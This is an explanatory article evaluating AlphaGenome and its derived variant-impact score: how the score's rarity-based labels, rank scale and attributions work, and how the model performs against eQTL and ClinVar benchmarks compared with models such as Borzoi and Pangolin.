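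xᵢ stands for each of the 16 inputs other than the insertion and deletion flags. The weight gᵢ is the same for all variants, and vᵢ is the weight for this variant. The term b contains everything that doesn't multiply an input, including a small adjustment for insertions and deletions.

Suppose a variant has a splicing value of 2, a conservation value of 1, and zero for everything else. With made-up fixed weights of 0.3 for splicing and 0.2 for conservation, it would score 0.8. If the network detects a combination that tends to go with harm, it might add 0.9 to the splicing weight and 0.1 to the conservation weight. The score would then be 1.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1, or 2.7. For a variant with no effect on splicing, the network could produce quite different weights.

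Switzerland Omics reports that the network has only two layers, of 16 or 32 units each, and that the weights it produces can't be negative. The released score is the average of six such networks with slightly different settings. These networks are tiny compared with AlphaGenome, which has 450 million parameters, but their small size is sensible given how unreliable the training labels are.

### Rarity as a substitute for harm

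To train the model, the developers needed many examples of variants that matter and variants that don't. Clinical databases classify variants this way, but relatively few of those variants are in non-coding DNA far from any gene, and any used for training can't serve as a fair test afterwards. The developers instead labelled a variant "proxy impactful" if its frequency in gnomAD was below 0.1% and "proxy neutral" if it was higher. At a frequency of 0.1%, one in a thousand copies of the chromosome has the variant, so about one person in 500 carries it.

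Natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare. If carriers of a variant have 10% fewer children than other people, its frequency falls by about a tenth in each generation. Starting from 1%, it would drop below 0.1% in 22 generations, or around 600 years. A common variant is therefore unlikely to do strong harm before or during the years when people have children.

The reverse argument, that a rare variant is likely to have an effect, is much weaker, because every new mutation starts out in one person and most rare variants are rare simply because they are recent. The great majority of variants labeled "impactful" probably do nothing noticeable.

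A model can still learn from such labels. For example, if 50 of 1,000 rare variants and 5 of 1,000 common variants destroy a splice site, then 91% of the variants that destroy one are rare, compared with about 49% of the rest. A model trained to predict rarity will therefore give splice-site damage a large weight, even though 95% of the rare variants don't have it. The harmless rare variants add noise, but they mostly resemble the common ones, so they don't shift the weights in a consistent direction.

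For each ancestry group, gnomAD gives an estimate of a variant's frequency that is set below the observed frequency to allow for chance in who took part. The developers based the label on the highest of these estimates. If a variant appears 10 times in 10,000 copies, its observed frequency is 0.1% but the lower estimate is about 0.05%. Using the highest estimate makes sense because a variant that is common in any group has evidently done little harm there, even if it is rare elsewhere.

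Some letters mutate more often than others, which could also bias the model. A C followed by a G is especially likely to mutate to a T. Such changes arise repeatedly in different families, so they can become more common than equally harmless changes elsewhere. *Determinants of mutation susceptibility along the genome are largely invariant*, a study of mutations in human tissues, found that the surrounding sequence is the best predictor of the mutation rate at the scale of single letters.

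The developers corrected for this by sorting SNVs into 96 groups. There are six kinds of one-letter change if the two DNA strands count as equivalent, and each can have any of four letters on each side (6 × 4 × 4 = 96). They balanced the rare and common variants within each group, so the model can't tell them apart by recognising letters that mutate easily. They balanced insertions and deletions of up to ten letters by length.

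This correction may be incomplete. The same study found that over larger stretches of the genome, features such as chromatin accessibility predict the mutation rate better than the sequence does. If that also holds for the mutations that parents pass on, some regions will have more common variants for reasons unrelated to harm. Several of the AVI inputs describe accessibility or related features, so the model could still pick up a little of this pattern.

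Selection also does little to remove some variants involved in serious disease. A variant in the gene *APOE* substantially raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it usually begins long after people have had their children. Roughly a quarter of people with European ancestry carry the variant, so it counts as neutral under the frequency rule. Two copies of the sickle-cell variant cause sickle-cell disease, but a single copy protects against malaria, so the variant is far too common in parts of Africa to count as impactful. More generally, a variant that does harm only in two copies can persist for a long time in healthy carriers.

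A wrong label on one variant hardly matters, because the model receives only the 18 inputs and not the variant's identity. The *APOE* variant can still get a high score if its inputs resemble those of rarer harmful variants. But the model would tend to underrate a whole class of variants with similar inputs and little effect on how many children carriers have, such as those that act mainly in ageing tissue. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help.

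Switzerland Omics also objects that the 0.1% cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because selection is a matter of degree. A variant with a frequency of 0.09% gets the opposite label from one at 0.11%, while variants at 0.11% and 40% get the same label. Switzerland Omics still welcomes the decision not to train on clinical labels, and the developers could test the trained score against the clinical database ClinVar.

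### The scale

The model's raw score has no natural unit, so the developers convert it to a rank among all SNVs. If a variant has rank r, counting from the highest raw score down, and there are N variants in total, then

AVI = −10 log₁₀(r / N)

A variant 1% of the way down the list has r / N = 0.01. The base-10 logarithm of 0.01 is −2, so the variant's AVI score is 20. Each additional 10 points makes the group of variants that score at least that high ten times smaller, and each additional 3 points roughly halves it.

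| AVI score | Share of SNVs with this score or higher | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.4 billion |
| 10 | 10% | 880 million |
| 20 | 1% | 88 million |
| 30 | 0.1% | 8.8 million |
| 40 | 0.01% | 880,000 |

A score of 20 puts an SNV in the top 1%, and 88 million other SNVs score about as high or higher. It doesn't mean the SNV has a 99% probability of causing disease, because the top 1% always contains 1% of SNVs, however many of them are harmful. If 9 million SNVs in the whole genome could cause disease, for example, at most about one in ten of those scoring above 20 could do so.

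Geneticists will know the formula behind the AVI score from the PHRED scale, which DNA sequencing machines use to report the quality of each letter. On that scale, 20 means a 1% chance that the letter is wrong. The AVI score replaces the probability with a rank, as does CADD, an older score for ranking variants. *Investigating the genetic architecture of eye colour in a Canadian cohort* uses CADD in this way, treating a score of 20 or more as the top 1%. An AVI score of 20 also marks the top 1%, but not necessarily the same variants. Researchers have looked up precomputed scores like CADD for years, so the Atlas is new mainly in the predictions behind its ranking.

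The scaled score is also easy to confuse with the raw one, since the download contains both. The ARGUS paper reports an AVI score of 0.570 for rs6983267 and interprets it as "high predicted regulatory impact". A scaled score of 0.570 would be very low, because scaled scores are based on rank and about 88% of SNVs would score at least as high. The description can be right only if 0.570 is a raw score, which is hard to judge without its rank.

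A clinical team can't use the scale alone to estimate how many variants in a patient's genome will pass a given threshold, although Agentpedia suggests it can. The ranking covers all possible changes, whereas a patient carries about 4 million SNVs, most of them common. If those were a random sample of all possible changes, about 40,000 would score above 20. The true number should be well below that, since the developers trained the model to give common variants low scores, but finding it requires counting in real genomes.

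The Atlas also ranks coding and non-coding variants together. The 2% of the genome that codes for proteins has about 180 million possible SNVs, twice as many as the top 1% of the ranking can hold. A non-coding variant with a moderate score may therefore rank quite high among non-coding variants. Researchers who study only non-coding DNA can rank those variants separately, which seems better than using a fixed cut-off for the whole genome.

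### Which inputs account for a score

For every AVI score, the Atlas gives the contribution of each of the 18 inputs. The developers calculate these contributions with SHAP, a method that divides credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory. The rule is needed because an input's contribution can depend on which other inputs the model already has.

In an invented example, a variant's raw score is 0.2 with typical values for all inputs, 1.2 with only its actual splicing value filled in, 0.6 with only its actual conservation value, and 2.6 with both. Splicing adds 1.0 if it is filled in first and 2.0 if it is filled in after conservation, so its attribution is the average, 1.5. Conservation adds 0.4 or 1.4, so its attribution is 0.9. The two attributions add up to 2.4, the difference between 0.2 and 2.6. With 18 inputs, SHAP averages over all possible orders in the same way or approximates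 that average.

These parts describe the raw score. They don't add up on the rank scale, because the same increase in the raw score can change a variant's rank by many points in one part of the list and by only a few in another.

The attributions can save a researcher a lot of time by narrowing down what to check. If most of a score comes from splicing, the researcher can look at the splicing predictions first and then measure RNA from the patient's cells. In the Broad Institute's work on *DNM1*, a gene linked to severe epilepsy, the predictions underlying a high score pointed to a false splice site.

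SHAP explains how the AVI model arrived at a score, which may differ from how the cell works. If AlphaGenome wrongly predicts the loss of a splice site, the attributions will still assign the high score to splicing. A score that comes mostly from conservation doesn't indicate a mechanism. Inputs that measure nearly the same thing also split the credit. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq both measure accessibility, so a variant that closes a stretch of DNA may have two modest attributions where a single combined input would have had a large one. It's better to add up the attributions of related inputs before comparing them with the rest.

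### A dictionary of motifs

The Atlas amounts to in silico mutagenesis of the entire genome, so it can show how much each letter contributes to many different predictions. Cheng and colleagues used these contributions to find more than 2,500 motifs, which are short sequences that recur across the genome and influence the predictions. They also mapped where each motif occurs.

An ordinary motif search turns up many chance matches, which the contributions help to identify. A match is probably accidental if changing its letters has no predicted effect, but a protein may well bind there if the predicted effect is large. The method also doesn't need a list of known motifs, so it can find sequences that no one has yet connected to a protein.

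The compendium also records whether each motif appears to activate genes, repress them, or change the accessibility of the DNA in different cell types. Wen describes the result as a searchable dictionary of non-coding DNA. Its entries are based on AlphaGenome's predictions, so a motif that works only in a cell type absent from the training data could easily be missing. A motif alone often can't identify which protein binds there, since related transcription factors tend to bind almost the same sequence.

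Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert at the Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City used the resource to study the long-standing problem of distinguishing transcription factors by their function. Some make a stretch of DNA accessible, which lets other proteins bind, but don't turn on a gene themselves. Others do this and also activate genes. A map of accessibility doesn't show the difference, because the DNA is open in both cases.

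The Atlas has predictions for both accessibility and RNA at the same DNA letters, so researchers can compare the two. If changing a motif lowers both, the factor that binds there probably opens the DNA and helps activate the gene. If accessibility falls but the amount of RNA stays the same, the factor probably only opens the DNA. SiliconANGLE reports that the Stowers researchers also identified repressors that leave the DNA accessible but keep the gene from switching on. Breaking such a repressor's motif should raise the amount of RNA with little change in accessibility. These cases are perhaps the most useful, since the region would look active on an accessibility map even though the gene is off.

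Zeitlinger said that mapping these factors without the Atlas "would not have been possible", because the experiments would take too much work. A laboratory would have to disrupt each motif in each cell type and measure both accessibility and RNA. Cheng and colleagues did check some of the predicted binding with ChIP-nexus, a method that locates a protein on DNA with nearly single-letter precision. According to Switzerland Omics, they tested three transcription factors and found signs of binding at the predicted motifs, including differences between cell types. This supports the binding map for at least those three factors. ChIP-nexus doesn't test whether a protein opens the DNA, activates a gene or represses one, so the classification of factors by function still depends largely on AlphaGenome's predictions.

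## Tests against measured gene activity

Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's predictions with laboratory measurements. They tested how well the model predicts genome tracks for parts of the genome it did not train on, and then tested it on variants that earlier studies had linked to molecular differences between people, such as more or less RNA from a gene. The variant tests are closer to what geneticists need. They are also harder, because a single variant usually changes how much RNA a gene makes by far less than the thousandfold difference that can easily exist between two genes.

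### Predicting tracks for withheld DNA

The developers used the models trained on only part of the genome for the track tests. On 22 of 24 tasks, AlphaGenome did better than the strongest outside model for that task.

A comparison between two models is fair only if neither trained on the test DNA. To compare AlphaGenome with Enformer, the developers therefore trained a separate version of AlphaGenome on Enformer's training regions. The main competitor was Borzoi, which Linder, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe in *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence as a unifying model*. For that comparison, the developers used Borzoi's division of the genome into training and test regions and gave AlphaGenome extra outputs to match Borzoi's tracks.

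They report most gains as a relative improvement, for which Avsec and Latysheva give the formula in the June 2025 preprint:

relative improvement = 100 × (AlphaGenome − competitor) / (competitor − chance)

If guessing scores 0.5, the competitor 0.75 and AlphaGenome 0.80, the relative improvement is 20%, because AlphaGenome's lead of 0.05 is a fifth of the competitor's 0.25 lead over guessing. Some of the gains in the *Nature* paper follow.

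| Track test | Competitor | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in gene expression between cell types | Borzoi | 14.7% |
| Contact maps | Orca | 6.3% |
| Differences in contact maps between cell types | Orca | 42.3% |
| Total signal where RNA copies start (PRO-cap) | ProCapNet | 15% |
| Shape of the accessibility signal (DNase-seq) | ChromBPNet | 9.5% |
| Shape of the accessibility signal (ATAC-seq) | ChromBPNet | 1.6% |

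A large percentage gain can start from a low base, so the 42.3% doesn't mean that AlphaGenome predicts those differences well. Some comparisons are also narrow. According to the preprint, the comparison with ChromBPNet used only five experiments because the developers required both models to have been trained on exactly the same data.

AlphaGenome predicts the overall level of gene expression well, but it is less accurate at predicting how a gene's expression differs between cell types. In a made-up example, one gene makes 100 units of RNA in the liver and 110 in the brain, and another makes 1 and 2. A model that predicts 105 for the first gene and 1.5 for the second, in both tissues, ranks the genes perfectly in each tissue but predicts no difference between the tissues. To test how well AlphaGenome predicts such differences, the developers subtracted each gene's average over all tracks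 and correlated the remaining predicted and measured values. Avsec and colleagues call predicting these differences "a challenging task", and AlphaGenome has similar difficulty with splicing that varies between tissues. This is a real limitation for researchers who want to know where in the body a variant acts.

### Finding eQTLs and their likely causes

The developers used the distilled student model for the variant tests, and it matched or beat the best outside model on 25 of 26. The specialised model Pangolin did slightly better on the remaining test, a reporter assay of splicing. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a count of 24 of 26 when it announced AlphaGenome.

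Several of these tests use eQTLs (expression quantitative trait loci), which are variants statistically associated with differences in a gene's activity between people. To find them, the GTEx project compared the DNA and RNA of hundreds of donors. If donors with zero, one and two copies of the alternative allele make an average of 10, 8 and 6 units of RNA from a gene, each copy is associated with a drop of 2 units, which gives an effect size of −2. GTEx first puts each gene's values on a standard scale, so its effect sizes are not in units of RNA.

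Because people usually inherit neighbouring variants together, the developers used fine-mapped eQTLs. The fine-mapping method, SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), treats a gene's expression as the sum of a few separate genetic effects. For each effect, it divides the probability of being the cause among the candidate variants. It also estimates each variant's effect size, accounting for its neighbours.

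The GTEx data in AlphaGenome's training were averages over donors, so the model could not have memorised these effects.

### Right direction, wrong size

The largest eQTL comparison covers 17,675 combinations of fine-mapped SNV, gene and tissue. Avsec and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if one list reverses the other. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50. When they compared only the sizes of the effects, ignoring plus and minus signs, it fell to 0.10.

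AlphaGenome often correctly predicts whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's expression, but its predictions are little help in determining which of two eQTLs has the larger effect. The following invented numbers show how both can be true.

| Variant | Measured effect | Predicted effect | Measured size | Predicted size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | −5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
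| 4 | +2 | +6 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | +3 | +1 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | +5 | +4 | 5 | 4 |

This model correctly predicts whether each of the six variants raises or lowers expression. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects is 0.77 when the direction of each effect is included and 0.09 when only the sizes are compared. The first figure is high mainly because every variant that lowers expression ranks below every variant that raises it in both the predicted and measured rankings.

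The signed correlation also depends on which allele of each variant is chosen as the reference, and that choice is a convention. If the other allele of variants 1, 2 and 3 were the reference, all the measured and predicted effects would be positive and the signed correlation would drop to 0.09, with no change in the biology or the model.

AlphaGenome's signed rank correlation of 0.50 is about what one would expect from a model that predicts the directions of effects well but their sizes very poorly. Suppose half of the variants raise expression and half lower it, and a model gets a share p of the directions right but assigns the sizes at random. In a large set of variants, its signed rank correlation would be about 0.75 × (2p − 1), which is 0.75 if every direction is right and 0.50 if 83% are right.

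The model's errors may not fully explain the low result of 0.10. On GTEx's standard scale, the same percentage change counts as a larger effect in a gene whose expression varies little between people. The comparison also includes only effects strong enough for GTEx to detect, which narrows the range of effect sizes and makes them harder to rank.

AlphaGenome still does better than its predecessors. Averaged over 49 GTEx tissues, its signed rank correlation is 0.49, against 0.39 for Borzoi. For direction alone, its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is 0.80, against 0.75 for Borzoi. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen variant that raises expression gets a higher score than one that lowers it. Avsec and colleagues also report a 25.5% relative improvement in predicting the direction of eQTL effects. This figure probably describes the correlations,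 which improve by about 26%, because AUROC improves by only 20% when measured above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Accessibility and SPI1 binding

The developers ran similar tests on variants associated with chromatin accessibility and with the binding of SPI1, a transcription factor in blood cells. They used Pearson's correlation for these, which compares the values themselves rather than their order. They also computed it for the eQTLs, so the results can be compared directly.

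| Measured effect of the variant | Type of correlation | With the sign | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | Spearman | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gene expression | Pearson | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Chromatin accessibility | Pearson | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| SPI1 binding | Pearson | 0.55 | 0.12 |

For the accessibility figures, the developers compared AlphaGenome's predictions for one line of white blood cells with the effects of variants in people of African ancestry. Accessibility is the only one of the three effects whose size AlphaGenome predicts moderately well, probably because it is measured at the variant itself. To change expression, a variant has to alter a control region, which then has to act on a gene that may be far away.

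SPI1 binding is just as local, however, and there the size correlation is only 0.12. Closeness alone doesn't make an effect easy to predict.

AlphaGenome predicted the direction of effects on accessibility better than ChromBPNet in all five datasets, with an average relative improvement of 8.0%. The datasets cover people of different ancestries, and some come from particular cell types, such as microglia, the immune cells of the brain.

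### Distance from the gene

AlphaGenome's eQTL predictions get worse as the variant gets farther from where copying of the gene starts. The model slightly outperforms Borzoi for variants more than 35,000 letters away, and its highest-scoring predictions usually get the direction of the effect right at any distance. But Avsec and colleagues list predicting the effects of control regions more than 100,000 letters away among the model's unsolved problems.

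Another test of the effect of distance used experiments in which researchers had switched off individual enhancers and recorded which genes responded. AlphaGenome identified the affected genes better than Borzoi, especially when the enhancer was more than 10,000 letters away, and did nearly as well as a model trained on this task. But both AlphaGenome and Borzoi underestimated the effect of very distant enhancers. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration* found the same tendency in reporter assays.

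The haematologist Marc Mansour spent years working out the leukaemia mutations near *TAL1* in the laboratory. He told Zimmer that AlphaGenome's results for them were "quite mind-blowing", but said that its predictive power fades with distance from the gene. The *TAL1* mutation described earlier is about 7,500 letters from the gene, well within the range where the model does best. A million-letter input lets AlphaGenome take distant DNA into account, but doesn't guarantee that the model has learned what that DNA does.

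### Making fewer predictions to get more of them right

A researcher can choose to use only the strong predictions. Avsec and colleagues looked for the score above which 90% of predicted directions are right. For AlphaGenome, 41% of GTEx eQTLs scored above that threshold, compared with 19% for Borzoi. Out of 1,000 eQTLs, a researcher would use AlphaGenome's predictions for 410, of which about 41 would be wrong, and leave the other 590 undecided.

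The developers also looked at eQTLs whose predicted effects were larger than those of 99% of common variants. For these, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects rose to 0.73, compared with 0.61 for Borzoi. This is perhaps the most useful result in the paper, because it describes something a laboratory might do. However, AlphaGenome's figure appears to include the signs of the effects. If so, it could come largely from predicting their directions correctly, so it is weak evidence that the model predicts their sizes well, even for strong effects.

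The same approach can suggest how variants from association studies act. Avsec and colleagues took 18,537 groups of candidate variants, each likely to contain the causal one, and used a score cut-off that gives 80% accuracy on eQTLs. AlphaGenome predicted a direction of effect for at least one variant in 49% of the groups. The share fell to 11% in a stricter version that weighted each variant by its probability of being causal. Nobody has measured the true directions for these groups, so the percentages show how often AlphaGenome makes a prediction, not how often it is correct.

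### Picking the causal variant from its neighbours

Avsec and colleagues also tested whether AlphaGenome could distinguish fine-mapped eQTLs from other variants at similar distances from a gene. The AUROC was 0.68, about the same as Borzoi's. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on AlphaGenome's scores for several kinds of output. This raised the AUROC to 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Borzoi, the previous best.

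AlphaGenome has no clear advantage on this task unless a second model is trained on its output. Using its scores for accessibility, splicing and other properties gave better predictions than using the expression scores alone, so researchers should probably not rank candidates for an expression effect by the expression score only.

In *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, an outside group (Sun, Mews and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on people who were not GTEx donors. They used blood samples from 668 African American, Caribbean Hispanic and non-Hispanic white participants in an Alzheimer's disease study. They first tested ordinary eQTLs, without fine-mapping, and AlphaGenome's rank correlation with the measured effects was never above 0.138. Even for variants within 3,000 letters of a gene's start, AlphaGenome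 and Borzoi predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 50% to 55% of the time.

Even a perfect model would do badly on this test, because many ordinary eQTLs only lie near the causal variant, and the right prediction for them is no effect. When the researchers kept only variants with at least a 90% probability of being causal, the correlation for those nearest the gene rose to 0.747 in African American participants and 0.804 in white participants. The Caribbean Hispanic group had too few such variants to calculate a correlation.

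The researchers also measured how well the models separated likely causal variants from unlikely ones at similar distances.

| Participants | Likely causal variants scored by AlphaGenome | AlphaGenome AUROC | Borzoi AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 79 | 0.820 | 0.837 |
| Caribbean Hispanic | 51 | 0.758 | 0.714 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 130 | 0.756 | 0.743 |

With so few variants, the small differences between the two models don't mean much. The higher scores for African American participants are more consistent, appearing in both models. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-mapping may be more accurate in this group, not that the models capture its biology better. People of African ancestry tend to inherit DNA in shorter blocks, which leaves fewer neighbouring variants to confuse with the causal one. Sun and colleagues recommend using the scores to help prioritise fine-mapped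 variants, but not on their own as predictions of effect size.

### Predicting one person's gene expression

All these tests score one variant at a time. To predict how active a gene is in a particular person, a model has to combine the effects of many variants, so it needs to get the size of each effect right as well as the direction. If one variant raises expression and another lowers it, the result depends on which effect is larger.

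Avsec and colleagues did not test how well AlphaGenome predicts differences in gene expression between people, which they call a known weakness of such models. Shen (2025) tested this in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*. Shen gave AlphaGenome the DNA sequences of GTEx donors around 300 genes and checked, for each gene in each tissue, whether donors with higher predicted expression had more measured RNA.

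AlphaGenome's correlation was positive in 2,459 of 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, or 72%. Enformer's was positive in 45%, less than the 50% expected by chance. For the gene *CUTALP* in the lung, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome. But in more than a quarter of the combinations, AlphaGenome tended to predict higher expression for people who had lower expression.

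Shen also trained two much simpler kinds of statistical model on the donors' own DNA and RNA, separately for each gene. These generally did better than AlphaGenome. The better of the two, a random forest, did significantly worse than AlphaGenome in only 63 combinations. AlphaGenome was at some disadvantage because it had never trained on data from individual people. Still, for a gene with plenty of such data, a simple model is probably the better choice.

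### What each design choice contributed

The developers also ran ablation studies, in which they removed or changed one part of the design, trained the model again and measured the difference. They repeated most of these runs four times with different random starting points, because results vary between runs of the same design.

Training on tracks at single-letter resolution gave the best results, mainly for splicing and accessibility. Contact maps, histone modifications and many of the variant scores hardly benefited. Those scores add up or average the signal over a larger region anyway, so single-letter output seems to matter more for predicting tracks accurately than for scoring most variants.

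**Sequence length.** Models trained on sequences of 32,000 DNA letters or fewer did worse than those trained on sequences of a million, even when the developers gave them a million letters at test time. The full model also got steadily worse with shorter inputs, but on a short input it often did about as well as a model trained at that length. Researchers can therefore use shorter inputs to save time without switching models.

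**Ensembling and distillation.** The student of 64 teachers performed about as well as an average of four separate models, and sometimes better. Distillation helped with some variant tasks even with one teacher, so the benefit can't come only from averaging out the teachers' errors. The random mutations in the student's training data seem to matter a lot. Without them, the score for eQTL direction fell by 0.06, while most other variant scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.015. AlphaGenome leads Borzoi on eQTL direction by 0.05, so the mutations account for the whole lead if both figures are on the same AUROC scale.

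Models trained on all the data types generally did better than those trained on one group, such as expression or splicing. The benefit was clear for eQTLs, but accessibility data alone were enough to predict how variants affect accessibility. Leaving out any one group usually did little harm, presumably because the others contain much of the same information. For variant effects, most of the gain came from combining expression and accessibility data, and each further type added less.

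### How much weight the results can bear

The tests are good evidence that AlphaGenome was the best general model of its kind when the paper appeared, but its predictions can still be weak. It can beat Borzoi on eQTLs with a rank correlation of only 0.10 for effect size. The developers also chose the tests and the competing models. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the results "promising rather than final" until more groups reproduce them and test the model on evaluations fixed in advance.

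David Kelley's verdict of "incremental but real progress" seems about right. Kelley, who co-wrote the paper on Borzoi, the main competitor, also said in Scientific American's *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA’s ‘dark matter’* that the developers had pushed the field forward "a little bit" on the best available evaluations.

Xianghua Li of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that on each prediction AlphaGenome performs "as well as the best existing tools, but not better". This is fair for identifying causal eQTLs without extra training, but it understates how well AlphaGenome predicts whether they raise or lower gene activity. Li thinks the main advance is that one system makes so many kinds of prediction.

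Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Zimmer of AlphaGenome and similar programs, "I see no value in them at all right now." He objects partly because scientists still disagree about which splice sites are real. This disagreement especially affects the track tests, because their training data and test data come from the same kinds of experiment. If an experiment produces false splice sites everywhere, a model that learns to reproduce them will score better on withheld DNA. The objection applies less to the eQTL tests, where the answers come from differences between people.

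*Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, 2026) points to other gaps: complex variants, combinations of variants in one genome, and the lack of rigorous tests against experiments on distant control regions. Fine-mapped eQTLs are also mostly common variants, whereas the variants behind rare diseases are often very rare, so good results on eQTLs don't guarantee good results on rare-disease variants.

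The eQTL tests also don't show whether a variant causes disease, because GTEx compared donors' RNA, not their health. Avsec and colleagues also tested variants that probably affect traits or diseases. Very high AlphaGenome scores were much more common among these variants than among matched controls, but requiring such high scores missed many of the variants, especially those from association studies.

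## Tests against variants already classed as harmful or harmless

A change in gene activity may not harm a person, so developers also test these tools on variants that experts have already classed as harmful or harmless. Most of these variants come from ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their relation to disease. Clinical testing laboratories, research laboratories and expert groups submit the classifications, which range from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing). They put variants they couldn't decide on in a middle category, "uncertain significance".

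*Incorporating LLM Embeddings for Variation Across the Human Genome* counts over 300,000 ClinVar variants with high-quality clinical annotations, about 0.003% of all possible SNVs. These are far from a random sample, because laboratories mostly submit variants found while testing patients, usually in genes that doctors already link to a disease. Tests of prediction tools also have to leave out variants of uncertain significance, which have no agreed answer to compare predictions with. Laboratories most need help with these variants, so ClinVar results probably make any tool look a little better than it is.

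### Counting false leads

A test can classify 99% of a patient's variants correctly and still produce a list made up mostly of false leads. Suppose a patient has 10,000 candidate variants, one of which causes the disease. If the test flags that variant but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, the researcher gets a list of about 101 variants, only one of which is the cause.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, accounts for these false leads. Precision is the share of flagged variants that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful variants that the test flags. Lowering the cut-off for flagging a variant catches more harmful variants but usually flags more harmless ones too. AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision measured each time the cut-off drops far enough to catch another harmful variant.

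In a made-up list of 1,000 variants, the three harmful ones rank 1st, 4th and 10th. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, which averages to an AUPRC of about 0.6. The list's AUROC, which is the chance that a harmful variant outranks a harmless one, is 0.997, even though seven of the top ten variants are harmless. Goodfire, an AI company, reports an AUROC of 0.997 for its own method on 839,000 SNVs from ClinVar. That is a very good result, but it doesn't show how many harmless variants a user would have to check to find the harmful ones.

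AUPRC also has a drawback, because it depends on how common harmful variants are among those tested. A random score gets about 0.05 if 5% of the variants are harmful and 0.5 if half of them are. A cutoff that catches 80% of harmful variants and flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 90% if a tenth of the variants are harmful, but below 1% among the patient's 10,000 candidates. So AUPRC is useful for comparing two scores on the same set of variants, but a high value on ClinVar does not mean that a score will produce a short list for a patient.

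### The AVI score by type of variant

Agentpedia gives the following AUPRC values from the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, for separating pathogenic from benign variants in ClinVar.

| Type of variant | AVI | Closest competitor | Competitor's AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intronic | 0.76 | GPN-Star-V | 0.44 |
| Synonymous | 0.57 | CADD v1.7 | 0.35 |
| 3-prime untranslated | 0.50 | GPN-Star-M | 0.18 |
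| Protein-altering | 0.90 | GPN-Star-V | 0.86 |
| 5-prime untranslated | 0.26 | GPN-Star-V | 0.27 |

Intronic variants lie in introns, the stretches that splicing removes. A synonymous variant changes a letter of the protein code but not the amino acid, since several three-letter sequences can specify the same amino acid. The untranslated regions are the parts of the finished RNA before the protein code (5-prime) and after it (3-prime).

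GPN-Star is a model of evolutionary conservation. Benegas, Albors and colleagues trained an earlier model in the same family, GPN-MSA, on the aligned genomes of many species.

AVI's lead is small for protein-altering variants, and that row provides little information about AlphaGenome because AVI also draws on AlphaMissense. The large leads are all for variants that lie outside protein-coding DNA or don't change the protein's sequence, where AlphaGenome's predictions should matter most.

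The 0.01 difference for 5-prime untranslated variants is practically a tie, and both scores are low. One likely reason for the low scores is that none of AlphaGenome's 11 output types measures protein production. A variant in this region can change how much protein a cell makes from its RNA without changing the RNA's amount or splicing, for example by creating a false signal to start making the protein. Google DeepMind calls AVI best in class on "many" tests of pathogenicity and rare disease, so this result doesn't contradict its claim.

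### How much of the lead comes from splicing

Much of AVI's lead of 0.32 on intronic variants probably comes from predicting splicing, since a conservation model doesn't predict where a cell cuts its RNA. A specialised splicing model might therefore come much closer to AVI's score.

Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome with such models, also on ClinVar. They used only its splicing predictions and divided the variants into three groups:

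- variants deep inside introns (more than 6 letters from a splice site), together with synonymous variants more than 3 letters from one
- variants close to a splice site
- variants that change an amino acid but that AlphaMissense considers likely to be benign

The last group is well chosen because faulty splicing is a plausible explanation when a variant causes disease even though the altered protein should work normally.

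Korean-language notes on the preprint *AlphaGenome Advancing Regulatory Variant Effect Prediction with a Unified DNA Sequence Model* (2025) report an AUPRC of 0.66 for AlphaGenome, higher than the splicing model Pangolin's. BestHub's *How AlphaGenome Predicts Regulatory DNA Variants with 1‑bp Precision* reports a 3% gain over the best earlier model for deep intronic variants. If both figures refer to the same variants, the earlier model scored about 0.64. The Atlas test used different variants, so its numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a laboratory that already uses Pangolin should expect a much smaller improvement in introns than the Atlas table suggests.

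An independent test supports the same conclusion. In *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models*, Robson and Ioannidis (2026) compared many models on a large set of standard tasks. One task uses just under 12,000 ClinVar variants, nearly half of them pathogenic. Scores have a maximum of 100 and are not AUPRC values.

| Method | Score on ClinVar variants |
|---|---|
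| Sei and Pangolin combined | 95.13 |
| AlphaGenome | 93.17 |
| Pangolin | 85.63 |
| CADD v1.7 | 84.64 |
| GPN-MSA | 80.72 |
| Type of variant alone | 76.74 |
| Sei | 50.85 |

Sei is an older model that predicts features such as accessibility and histone modifications from 4,000 letters of DNA. Pangolin, another model, uses about 10,000. Robson and Ioannidis reduced Sei's many outputs to one number, as AlphaGenome does, then added Pangolin's score. The combination beat AlphaGenome using inputs about a hundredth as long.

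They conclude that AlphaGenome's method of turning tracks into variant scores is valuable in itself and improves other models. They think AlphaGenome's advantage on this task may come largely from combining splicing and regulatory predictions in one model. They also cite earlier findings that models with long inputs don't make full use of distant DNA.

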